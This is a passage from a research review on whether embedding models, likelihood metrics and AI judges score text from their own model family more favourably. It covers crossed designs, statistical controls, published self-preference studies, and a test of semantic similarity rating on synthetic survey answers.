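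A difference in scale between the embedding models could explain the worked example without any family effect. If every difference under embedding model B were a quarter of its size under embedding model A, a real gap of 0.04 under A would be 0.01 under B. One remedy is to divide each model's scores by their standard deviation over a common set of texts. If the standard deviations were 0.08 for A and 0.02 for B, both gaps would be half a standard deviation and b would be zero. If both were 0.05, the gaps would be 0.8 and 0.2 standard deviations, and b would be 0.3. The common set should come from people or unrelated generators, because a family effect within it would distort the scale.

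Converting scores to ranks also removes differences in spread, but it discards the size of the gaps between scores. Rankings can agree closely even when there is a family effect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used three embedding models, including one from OpenAI and one from Qwen, to rank 703 pairs of language models by the similarity of their answers. The correlations between the rankings were 0.85 to 0.92. Correlations that high could still occur if a family effect moved only the pairs that include a related generator.

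Text length is harder to deal with, because it affects embedding models differently. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to various lengths and averaged the cosines between them. Going from 10 to 150 words raised the average from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE, while under mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Suppose generator A writes longer answers than generator B, and length affects embedding model A as it does BGE and embedding model B as it does mpnet. Generator A's answers would then look more alike only under embedding model A, just as they would with a family effect. If length affected both embedding models equally, the error would change q but not b.

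Comparing answers within narrow bands of length reduces the problem. Liu and Shu also offer a placebo test for studies that measure diversity, in which each text is replaced with a random one of about the same length from the whole collection and the analysis is repeated. They applied it to a finding by Liu that conservative comments, unlike liberal ones, had become more alike after late 2022. The random replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. In a crossed design, a researcher could draw the replacements from all the generators' answers. The replacements would then not depend on which generator wrote the original, so any bonus that remained would have to come from length.

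Embedding models may also process different amounts of the same answer. E5-large ignores everything after the first 512 tokens, so for longer answers, its scores and those of a model with a higher limit are based on different texts. Even when a model processes the whole text, the opening can affect the score more than the ending. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024), adding irrelevant text or deleting text at the start of a document lowered its cosine similarity with the original by up to 12.3% more than doing so at the end. A generator's stock opening phrase could therefore have a disproportionate effect on its scores. Cutting every answer to the same limit before embedding makes the comparison fair, but the result then applies only to the text that remains.

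The last problem concerns uncertainty. Researchers often collect several answers to each prompt, and these tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of answers to different prompts. Suppose a study has 40 prompts with 10 answers each from both generators, and computes b separately for each of the 400 pairs of answers. If these values have a standard deviation of 0.06 and are independent, the standard error is 0.06/√400 = 0.003, and an estimate of 0.015 is five standard errors from zero. If values from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error is

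0.003 × √(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.007

and the estimate is only about two standard errors from zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that this kind of correction roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test, where many questions shared a passage. The simplest solution is to average b within each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 40 averages. Another is to resample whole prompts at random, a method that the Python library described in *evalci* (2026) automates.

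### Useful controls

Human-written text belongs to no model family, so it can serve as a third generator with no family bonus. Suppose human answers score 0.760 under embedding model A and 0.655 under embedding model B. Generator A then scores 0.060 higher than the human text under embedding model A, which is from its own family, and 0.045 higher under embedding model B. The difference, 0.015, is generator A's family bonus. The same calculation for generator B also gives 0.015, which supports the assumption that the two bonuses are equal.

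But human text isn't fully neutral. Huang and colleagues found that some embedding models favour machine text in general and others favour human text. If embedding model A gave all machine text an extra 0.01, the calculation would overstate family A's bonus by 0.01 and understate family B's by the same amount, though the average of the two would still be right. Text from an unrelated generator avoids this error, so both controls are worth including.

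Paraphrasing tests whether style causes the effect. A model from a third family rewrites both generators' answers, and the researcher embeds the new versions. If the bonus came from the generators' styles, it should shrink, while a difference in content should remain. Chen and colleagues tried this with AI judges, using DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the answers. They measured bias as the difference between a judge's preference for its own answers and the preference of a panel of unrelated judges, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel so that it wouldn't judge its own wording. After the rewrite, the bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for one Llama model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for another. A bonus that survives paraphrasing could still come from style, because a rewrite doesn't remove every trace of the original generator.

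A word-overlap measure counts the words or short phrases that two texts share. It uses no embedding model, so it can't have a family effect. If generator A also leads on word overlap, embedding model A probably didn't create the whole lead. But word overlap misses synonyms and rewards copied phrases, so if it ranks the generators differently from the embedding model, that doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

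Running the analysis on data where the true bonus is known to be zero also helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. In a crossed design, a researcher could split generator A's answers at random, label one half "generator B" and calculate b. Repeating this many times shows how large the bonus can get by chance alone.

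### Using human scores to measure quality

Instead of cancelling quality out, a study can measure it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this for AI judges with a regression that predicts each judge's score from a human score for the same answer:

judge's score = α + δ(j) + β(j) × human score + γ(j) × own + λ(f) × family + η(d) + error

The constant α is common to all scores. δ(j) accounts for some judges giving higher scores than others, β(j) is how strongly judge j's scores follow the human ones, and η(d) adjusts for the aspect of quality being scored. "Own" is 1 when the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 when a different model in its family did. So γ(j) measures self-bias and λ(f) measures family bias. In the study's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so if two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's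 answer and 0.65 to its own.

Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated every answer on six aspects, such as helpfulness and completeness, and the average of their ratings was the human score. The same nine models then acted as judges.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly, especially for faithfulness to the source. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe the self-bias as comparable to a score difference of 0.02. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so even this small difference could change the order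 of two strong models.

The results held up when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length, and when they replaced the human scores with those of judges from a model family excluded from the rest of the analysis. The human ratings were noisy, however. Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement, although all three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time. As they acknowledge, any real quality that the ratings missed could show up as bias. Their standard errors also allow for unequal variances but not for correlation among the many scores that share a prompt, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

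Applying the method to embedding models requires several changes. An embedding model writes nothing, so the self-bias term disappears and only the family term remains. That term could be split in two, one for a shared base model and one for a shared developer. The human raters would have to judge how similar in meaning two texts are, because a helpful answer can differ greatly from the reference. The regression would then be

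cosine = δ(j) + β(j) × human similarity rating + g(i) + b × F(i, j) + error

The new generator term g(i) accounts for any quality that the raters miss, as long as it affects all the embedding models equally. A crossed design makes it possible to estimate this term. The slope β(j) accounts for differences in spread and also converts the bonus to points on the human scale. If an embedding model's cosine rises by 0.05 for each human point, a bonus of 0.015 equals 0.3 points.

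F(i, j) also needs a broader definition, because a cosine depends on two texts and either could come from the embedding model's family. A shared style can raise or lower the score depending on which texts have it, so the regression should estimate separate effects for an answer from that family, a reference from that family, and both together. Otherwise a positive and a negative effect could cancel out and look like no effect.

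## Do other model-based scorers favour text from their own family?

Researchers have tested for this bias in AI judges and in likelihood metrics, which score a text by the probability that a language model assigns to it. These tests provide only indirect evidence about embedding models, but they show whether a score can be affected when the writer and scorer belong to the same model family.

### Likelihood metrics

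A likelihood metric runs a language model over a finished text and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

score = Σ w(t) × log p(token t | earlier tokens, S)

The weight w(t) is normally the same for every token, and S is a second text that the model takes as input first. In summarization, S can be the source document (a reference-free score) or a human-written summary (a reference-based score).

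The reference-free version of the metric, which scores a summary by its average log-probability, is circular if the same model wrote the summary, because it recalculates the probabilities that guided the model's choice of words. Suppose two summaries are equally accurate, but the scoring model gives each token of one a probability of 0.5 and each token of the other 0.25. Their average log-probabilities are –0.69 and –1.39, so the first scores higher even though it is no more accurate.

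Real differences can be this large even when the scorer and the generator are different models from the same family. Awuni and colleagues, whose AI judges never scored their own answers, recorded the probabilities each judge assigned to the opening of every answer. The average log-probability per token was –0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and –1.38 for the rest. Every family's answers counted towards both averages, so the gap can't come from some families writing more predictably in general. In this study, text was especially predictable to related models, a possibility the search experiments had left open.

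Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that every reference-free metric is in effect a generator, because it assigns a score to any output for a given input. The text with the highest score is the output that the metric's own model favours. One of their examples is a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has quite a hangover. The German word for "hangover" also means "cat", and the translation metric Prism-src scored a version in which the man has a powerful cat higher (–0.4) than the correct human translation (–1.6).

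Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested likelihood metrics on a larger scale. They built 20 evaluators from BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and Cohere models, and had models from the same families summarize 500 documents from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. They rescaled each evaluator's scores so that the generator it scored lowest got 0 and the one it scored highest got 1, which removed differences in level and range between evaluators.

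Without a human reference summary, T5 evaluators tended to give T5 summaries higher scores than other evaluators did, and BART evaluators did the same for BART summaries. The bias was strongest when the evaluator and the generator also matched in size and fine-tuning. It was weaker with a human reference, probably because the metric then no longer repeats the generator's calculation. It calculates the probability of the summary given the reference, whereas the generator produced the summary from the source document.

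Length explains some of the pattern. BART models without fine-tuning wrote some of the longest summaries, and most BART evaluators gave longer summaries higher scores. A scorer that rewarded only length would therefore have seemed to favour BART. Most GPT evaluators did the same, and they also scored BART highly despite being from a different family. Liu and colleagues compared scores that were not adjusted for length, so the size of the remaining bias is unclear.

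They also compared the evaluators' scores with human ratings of summaries of 100 articles. Experts gave the BART and T5 summaries almost the same average, 4.57 and 4.52 out of 5, but BART evaluators scored the BART summaries higher and T5 evaluators scored the T5 summaries higher. None of the 20 evaluators agreed strongly with the experts. The sample is small, but it suggests that the evaluators' preferences were not based on quality alone.

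Scores depended on shared training data as well as shared model family. T5 evaluators fine-tuned on XSUM gave higher scores to summaries from BART models fine-tuned on XSUM than to summaries from T5 models without fine-tuning. XSUM's summaries are one sentence long, so the evaluators may simply have learned to give short summaries higher scores.

### AI judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Both ranks refer to the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

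All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models' names reduced the average by only 0.09 places, and removing the scoring criteria barely changed it. The bias therefore seems to come from something in the answers themselves.

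The differences between judges are harder to interpret, because answers that already rank high can't rise much further in the rankings. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded one place. It was 0.97 places, a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Whether judges favour other models in their family matters more for circular scoring than whether they favour themselves, because an embedding model is rarely the same model as the generator. Ansari and colleagues found that the two judges in a family ranked that family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. They caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, the average would have been roughly halved, to about 0.6, because half the rankings were of the other model's answers. Their results imply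 a bias of about 1.4 places towards a judge's own answers and 1.2 towards those of the other model in its family.

Other experiments, like that of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, have found smaller or less consistent effects. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses failed, it found that judges were modestly less likely to fail a response from their own family. Żatuchin also reviews an experiment by Philipp and colleagues in which doctors' ratings were the standard. Judges favoured related models by 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 in the Gemma family.

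*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent bias when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of how parts of a neural network work. The GPT judge scored the quality of the GPT and Gemini systems' descriptions at 0.48 and 0.60, and the Gemini judge scored them at 0.58 and 0.67. The crossed-design calculation gives a family bonus of [(0.48 – 0.60) – (0.58 – 0.67)]/2 = –0.015. The same calculation gives +0.055 for task accuracy, the other measure. The two results have opposite signs, and one pair of judges can't show whether model family explains either.

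Some reported biases come from comparisons that don't separate preference from quality. In *League of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI judges gave OpenAI answers an average of 79.94 and other answers 70.94, while DeepSeek judges showed a gap of 0.85. The paper acknowledges that better answers may explain part of the nine-point gap. The same problem exaggerated Qwen's bias in Awuni and colleagues' data.

The five older models that Żatuchin analysed showed no clear preference for their own text, but all strongly preferred machine text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people did so 36% of the time. The results may differ from those of the medical experiment because each pair of texts described the same item from the same facts. Doctors' questions leave more room for models to differ in what they include and how they explain it, so a judge has more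 of its family's habits to respond to.

### When one model writes the test and marks it

A model can also influence a result by writing the material for the test. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts for each of six language directions, four into English (from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo) and two from English (into Bemba and Aymara). All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the test rated the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted these ratings to ranks and compared each model's rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two.

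For translation into English, Gemini ranked 0.26 places higher on its own test, GPT 0.29 and Claude 0.55. With three models, the largest possible difference is two places. On average, every model came first on its own test. For translation out of English, the bias was at most 0.15 places in either direction.

To separate the effect of writing the test from that of marking it, Xu and colleagues had an unrelated translation metric do the marking. The bias fell to 0.12 places for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT and 0.09 for Claude. They conclude that writing the test and marking it are two sources of bias that compound each other. But when the models only marked translations of human-written texts, the bias was 0.30 for Gemini, 0.44 for GPT and 0.30 for Claude. For Gemini and GPT, that is more than in the combined test. The source texts were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they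 support a bias in marking more strongly than they support the claim that the two biases compound.

Writing the test might help a model because its texts resemble each other more than they resemble other models' texts. Xu and colleagues compared the texts using chrF, which measures shared character sequences without a language model. For each text, they averaged its similarity to the five closest other texts from the same model, and to the five closest from each of the other models. In Bemba, GPT's texts scored 37.8 against other GPT texts and about 32 against those from Gemini and Claude. A shared topic can't explain why GPT's texts were closer to each other, because only the other models' sets included a text on the same topic.

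This resemblance was strongest in languages that the models write poorly. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts were heavily repetitive. The resemblance largely disappeared in English, where Claude's texts scored 36.9 against each other and 36.8 and 36.5 against the other models' texts. Using each model's 50 most varied texts instead of its 50 least varied reduced the bias from writing the test. It fell from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini, from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT, and from 0.21 to slightly below zero for Claude.

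Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended chatbot questions. They describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean, which is true for Gemini and Claude, but GPT's bias was about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba. So fluent writing doesn't always remove the bias, and a study in English can't assume there is none.

### How a weak judge can look biased

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection to this research in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. Several earlier experiments selected cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right, and measured how often the judge voted for its own. A judge that couldn't answer a question correctly may also be unable to recognize the right answer, so these votes may not show favouritism. Even a judge that guessed at random would vote for its own wrong answer half the time.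 *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports the link between answering and judging. Across 11 models, those that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control, the evaluator-quality baseline. They kept the question and the right answer, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and had the judge vote again. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

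P(vote for own wrong answer) – P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

They applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in all. A few of the results show how much it can change:

| Judge and task | Votes for own wrong or worse answer | Difference from the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, following instructions | 49.8% | –0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, following instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
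| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general knowledge | 18.7% | –12.6 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | –22.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model chose its own worse answer about half the time, but it chose another model's worse answer just as often, as it would by guessing. The 32-billion-parameter model made fewer such mistakes, but it made about twice as many when the worse answer was its own as when another model had written it. The small model looks more biased in the uncorrected figures, but the larger one does after controlling for mistakes on other models' answers. This complicates a finding by Chen and colleagues, who measured less self-preference in larger models.

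On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in the earlier experiments. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists, but that earlier work greatly overstated it and often identified the wrong models as the most biased.

The control is imperfect because two wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are, and because other AI models decided which answer was worse on open-ended tasks. GPT-4's result of –22.8 points could mean that it was harsh on its own summaries, or that the replacement summaries were better than the ones they replaced. The researchers tried two stricter ways of choosing replacements and got consistent results, though with more uncertainty.

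A bigger problem for measuring family effects is that the replacement rule depends on whether an answer is wrong, not on which family it came from. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen answers and the replacement also comes from a Qwen model, the preference cancels out. The control can therefore show that a judge doesn't favour itself but fail to detect a preference for its family.

The objection applies to only part of the medical experiment. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The panel ranked the two Qwen models' answers at 6.5 and 7.0, so random errors by the Qwen judges would have moved their own answers up and looked like self-preference. Random errors can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers at about 1.7, because the other judges already placed them near the middle, at about 4.7. The GPT judge might have recognized strengths that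 the others missed, and a review by doctors that could help settle this was still incomplete.

### From probabilities and verdicts to vectors

The sizes of these biases don't carry over to cosine similarity, but some of the causes might.

Deutsch and colleagues replaced human references with the translations that Prism-src's own model favoured, then used BERTScore to measure how similar other systems' translations were to them. Across translation systems, the resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src's own. Some of that agreement may be because better systems do well on both measures. Still, it suggests that scoring a text by its probability under a model is much like scoring its similarity to that model's preferred output.

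BERTScore's embeddings came from BERT, not from Prism-src's translation model. Text from a model family may therefore score higher when a related model wrote the references, even if the embedding model is unrelated.

Awuni and colleagues' data give a reason to expect less of this bias to carry over to embedding models. When they adjusted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the estimated family preference fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale, though it remained statistically significant. They don't treat this as proof of cause, because predictable answers may also be better. Predictability, the measure that best tracked the bias, is based on probabilities, which an embedding model doesn't report. They also used cosines from an embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, to measure how similar in style the judge's and the candidate's writing was, and this similarity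 didn't predict the judges' preferences. But that model belonged to none of the four families, and an embedding model built from a Qwen generator might retain some of what makes Qwen text predictable to Qwen models.

Shared style and training data are more plausible sources of bias. The medical judges favoured their own answers even with the names hidden, so they were responding to the text, which is also what an embedding model processes. The XSUM result suggests that a scorer can favour a style it learned in training even when another family's model wrote the text. Qwen3 Embedding could have learned Qwen3-32B's style in the same way, but results from likelihood metrics and judges can't show whether it gives such text higher cosine similarities.

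Adapting the evaluator-quality baseline could help show whether embedding models favour text from their own family. An embedding model can score poorly without guessing, for example by placing a near-copy with a wrong fact closer to the original than a faithful rewrite. A researcher could pair each answer from a related generator with one from an unrelated generator that human raters judge equally close in meaning to the reference. If the related generator's answers still get higher cosine similarities, the difference could reflect a family effect or a style that any embedding model would reward. Scoring the same pairs with an unrelated embedding model, on a comparable scale, would help distinguish the two.

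## What did the direct test on synthetic survey answers find?

When a language model plays a survey respondent and answers in words, researchers have to convert each answer into a number. They can use the same language model, which is circular, or an embedding model from another company, through semantic similarity rating (SSR). Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tried both on answers written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and later added a third rater, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Claude and GPT-4o made almost the same errors when rating Claude's answers, so most of what looked like an effect of self-rating also appeared with an unrelated rater.

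This is a direct test of a language model rating its own text. The evidence on embedding models is still indirect, because neither of the two in the study is related to Claude.

### From an answer to a rating

SSR compares an answer with an anchor statement for each point on the scale. In Vera Pichardo's set for satisfaction, the anchor for 1 begins "Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time" and the anchor for 3 begins "It was okay."

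Suppose the answer's cosine similarities to anchors 1 to 5 are 0.78, 0.80, 0.83, 0.86 and 0.84. Real values are often this close together. Vera Pichardo found that they typically span only 0.05 to 0.10, because even opposite opinions about a product share a subject. Used directly as weights, these five numbers would count every point on the scale almost equally and give an average of 3.04. Min-max scaling therefore stretches them to run from 0 to 1:

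scaled similarity = (similarity – lowest) / (highest – lowest)

The result is 0, 0.25, 0.625, 1 and 0.75. A softmax then turns the scaled values into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(scaled(i)/τ) / Σ e^(scaled(j)/τ)

Lowering the temperature τ puts more of the probability on the nearest anchor. At τ = 0.2, the probabilities are 0.005, 0.016, 0.104, 0.680 and 0.195. The last step multiplies each point on the scale by its probability and adds the results. This gives 4.04, which rounds to a rating of 4.

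Maier and colleagues, who introduced SSR, used a version without softmax or rounding. They subtracted the lowest similarity from all five, then divided each result by their sum. In this example, that gives 0% to 1, 9.5% to 2, 23.8% to 3, 38.1% to 4 and 28.6% to 5. They did this with six sets of anchors and averaged the results, so each answer remained a distribution over the scale.

Under either version, the rating doesn't change if the answer shares a style equally with all five anchors. In the earlier model of shared style with a = 0.5, a similarity of 0.78 becomes 0.824 and 0.86 becomes 0.888, but the scaled values are still exactly 0, 0.25, 0.625, 1 and 0.75.

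The rating could change if a generator's usual phrasing resembled one anchor more than the others and a related embedding model gave that phrasing extra weight. A small effect could be enough, because scaling magnifies small differences. Raising only the similarity to the top anchor, from 0.84 to 0.88, moves the weighted mean from 4.04 to 4.58 and the rating from 4 to 5.

### The original study

Maier and colleagues compared simulated respondents with 9,300 people who took part in 57 surveys, each about a different idea for a personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-flash played the respondents and stated their purchase intent either as a number or in words. In direct rating, the model replied with a number from 1 to 5. Otherwise it wrote a short answer, which the researchers converted into a rating by two methods. In follow-up rating, a new instance of the same model rated the answer.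 SSR rated the same answer using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

They measured how well the simulated ratings matched the human ones as 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 70% of people choose 4 or 5 and every simulated respondent chooses 3, then 30% of the people but all of the simulated respondents are at 3 or below, so the gap is 0.70 and the match is 0.30.

| Rating method | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0-flash |
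|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up rating by the same model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| SSR | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Direct rating did badly because the models mostly answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5.

Replacing a circular rater may not explain GPT-4o's improvement from 0.72 to 0.88, which Vera Pichardo describes as consistent with a bias from self-rating. Follow-up rating also gives each answer a single whole number, while this version of SSR spreads it over several. If every simulated respondent gave the answer in the example above, a follow-up rater would presumably put them all at 4. SSR would put 24% at 3, 38% at 4 and 29% at 5, which looks much more like a group of people even though the respondents are identical. Maier and colleagues had also adjusted their anchors by hand to suit these 57 surveys. A cleaner test of circularity would have had Gemini rate GPT-4o's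 answers and GPT-4o rate Gemini's, in the same format as the self-ratings.

Simulated respondents can also closely match the distribution of human ratings while preferring different products. To check for this, Maier and colleagues correlated the products' average simulated and human ratings, then divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the human data allows. When they removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompts, the distribution match under SSR rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but the correlation fell from 91% of the possible maximum to 16% (50% with the best single set of anchors). By this measure, self-rating wasn't consistently worse than SSR. With demographic details, Gemini reached 92% by follow-up rating and 91% by SSR, and GPT-4o reached 85% by follow-up rating and 90% by SSR.

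Under SSR, GPT-4o scored 0.88 and Gemini scored 0.80. Because OpenAI also made the embedding model, GPT-4o's lead could come from a family effect or from better imitation of these consumers. The study used only one embedding model, so it can't show which. Other results give some reason to doubt a large family effect. When the simulated respondents read a text description of the product instead of seeing an image, the lead shrank to 0.84 against 0.80. When they also had no demographic details, both models scored 0.91. A general advantage for OpenAI text should have appeared there too, although a family effect on similarities doesn't have to change the distribution match by the same amount in every condition.

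Maier and colleagues also tried text-embedding-3-large and found virtually the same results. OpenAI also makes that model, so the check changed the embedding model's size but not its developer.

### Ratings of human-written answers

Before testing self-rating, Vera Pichardo measured each rater's accuracy on text that no model had written. The test set had 69 short answers on eight topics, such as satisfaction, trust and ease of use, and Pichardo gave each answer a reference rating from 1 to 5.

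| Rater | Matched the reference exactly | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 100% |
| SSR with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 77% | 100% |
| SSR with Voyage AI's voyage-3.5-lite | 65–67% | 91% |

The language models became slightly more accurate when their prompts left out the survey question, which SSR didn't use. Claude rose from 87% to 90%, and GPT-4o rose from 80% to 86% under a variant of the prompt with labels specific to the question. The missing question therefore doesn't explain SSR's lower accuracy. Vera Pichardo suggests that language models learn from their training data how opinions correspond to points on a scale, while SSR has to reconstruct this from distances.

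The wording of the anchors had a large effect. In a pilot with 17 answers, the best result with formal anchors such as "I am very dissatisfied. The experience was poor" was 53%. More vivid anchors raised it to 82%. The formal anchors repeat the same sentence pattern, so their vectors are close together and an answer is almost equally similar to all of them. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the vivid anchors.

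The choice of embedding model mattered as well. Voyage's model, unlike OpenAI's, has an optional setting that embeds the answer as a search query and the anchors as documents. Voyage's model matched the reference for 45 of the 69 answers with that setting off, and OpenAI's matched it for 53. People wrote these answers, so a family effect between generator and scorer can't explain the difference. On ease of use, SSR was right 100% of the time with OpenAI's model and 56% with Voyage's. On importance, it was right only 33% of the time with either model, which suggests that the anchors were the problem.

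These differences complicate any check for circular scoring, because an unrelated embedding model may also be more or less accurate than a related one, and that alone could change the ratings.

### Claude's ratings of its own answers

For the main experiment, Claude wrote five new answers for each of the 69 cases, in the voices of five personas with different styles, such as blunt or hesitant. The prompt specified how positive or negative each answer should be, using wording from the survey scale's labels. It avoided the wording of the SSR anchors because answers that copied those phrases would have made SSR look more accurate than it is. Claude, GPT-4o and SSR with Voyage's embeddings then rated all 345 answers. The error is the rating minus the target, the rating the prompt asked Claude to express.

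| Rater | Matched the target exactly | Within one point | Mean error | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (rating its own answers) | 73% | 100% | –0.23 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 100% | –0.15 | 0.229 |
| SSR with Voyage's embeddings | 50% | 90% | +0.08 | 0.870 |

Claude's ratings are too low on average, and their errors vary only a quarter as much as SSR's. These differences could arise because Claude wrote the answers, or because it is a language model that rates text by reading it. The GPT-4o row helps separate the two explanations, since GPT-4o is also a language model but did not write the answers. Without that row, the results would look like strong evidence of a self-rating effect.

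The gap in error variance is 0.657 between SSR and Claude and 0.641 between SSR and GPT-4o, so about 98% of the gap remains when the rater is unrelated to the writer. Claude's mean error is 0.31 points below SSR's and GPT-4o's is 0.23 points below, so about three-quarters of that difference also remains. Vera Pichardo therefore describes the low variance as a general property of ratings by language models.

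If self-rating had any effect, it was the opposite of the usual worry that a model will score its own work too highly, because Claude's ratings of its own answers were low. The comparison with AI judges is loose, however, since a 5 on the survey means that the imagined customer is delighted, not that Claude wrote well. A more natural sign of circularity would be Claude recognizing its own intentions and matching the targets unusually often, but GPT-4o matched them slightly more often than Claude did.

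The remaining difference of 0.08 points between Claude and GPT-4o could mean that Claude rates any text more strictly. On the human-written answers, Claude gave eight ratings that were one point too low and one that was one point too high, for a mean error of –0.10. Separating strictness from the effect of self-rating would require a crossed design, in which both models also rate answers written by GPT-4o.

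Vera Pichardo registered the hypotheses and tests before Claude wrote the answers, but added the GPT-4o control afterwards. She fixed the control's analyses before she knew its results. Selective reporting probably doesn't explain this result, because the result weakens the study's original case against self-rating.

The five registered tests provide less evidence than they appear to. Three were significant after correction for multiple testing, but two of those three are equivalent. One compares Claude's ratings with SSR's, and the other compares their errors, which are the ratings minus the same target. The target cancels out, so the two tests have identical statistics. The tests also treat the 345 answers as independent, although each case contributed five.

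### Is a smaller error variance a fault?

Vera Pichardo calls the low variance of the language models' errors "variance compression" and concludes that their ratings are artificially precise, so that researchers who use them will underestimate the uncertainty. There is a simpler explanation, which is that the language models were more accurate. For any rater,

error variance = average squared error – (mean error)²

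Claude never missed a target by more than one point, so each miss has a squared error of 1 and the average squared error equals the share of misses, 0.27. Subtracting the square of the mean error, 0.23², gives a variance of 0.217, which matches the reported 0.213 apart from rounding. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 0.25 – 0.15² = 0.228, against a reported 0.229. For these two raters, the error variance gives no information beyond the accuracy and the mean error. Low error variance is also not a fault in itself, since a perfect rater would have an error variance of zero.

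SSR's variance is high because it missed half the targets and missed a tenth of them by two points or more. Those large misses account for roughly half of its variance. Some of that variance may be what Vera Pichardo calls genuine measurement uncertainty, but it would be uncertainty about SSR's ratings and doesn't show how uncertain Claude's are.

A better reason for concern is that the two language models tended to make the same errors. They gave the same rating to 86% of the answers. If their errors had been independent, both would have been right about 55% of the time and both wrong in the same way at most 7% of the time, so they would have agreed on at most 62% of the answers. Agreement between two language models is therefore weaker evidence that a rating is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

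The shared errors have two possible explanations. Claude and GPT-4o may both read answers as more negative than people would. Or Claude may have written answers that were more negative than the prompt asked for, in which case both raters were right and the target was wrong. The low ratings were concentrated where the target was 2. Claude's mean error there was –0.66, and because its ratings were never off by more than one point, it must have given a 1 to at least 66% of those answers. This would happen if Claude tended to write furious complaints when asked for mild dissatisfaction.

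Vera Pichardo instead suggests that Claude may have written vividly and read conservatively, because it wrote with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7) and rated with none. The study didn't test this explanation. Both methods were less accurate on generated answers than on human ones, by 14 percentage points for Claude and 15 for SSR. Vera Pichardo concludes that generated text is harder to rate, but answers that missed their targets would also lower both figures by a similar amount. Asking people to rate the 345 answers could settle the question by giving the study a standard based on what the answers express.

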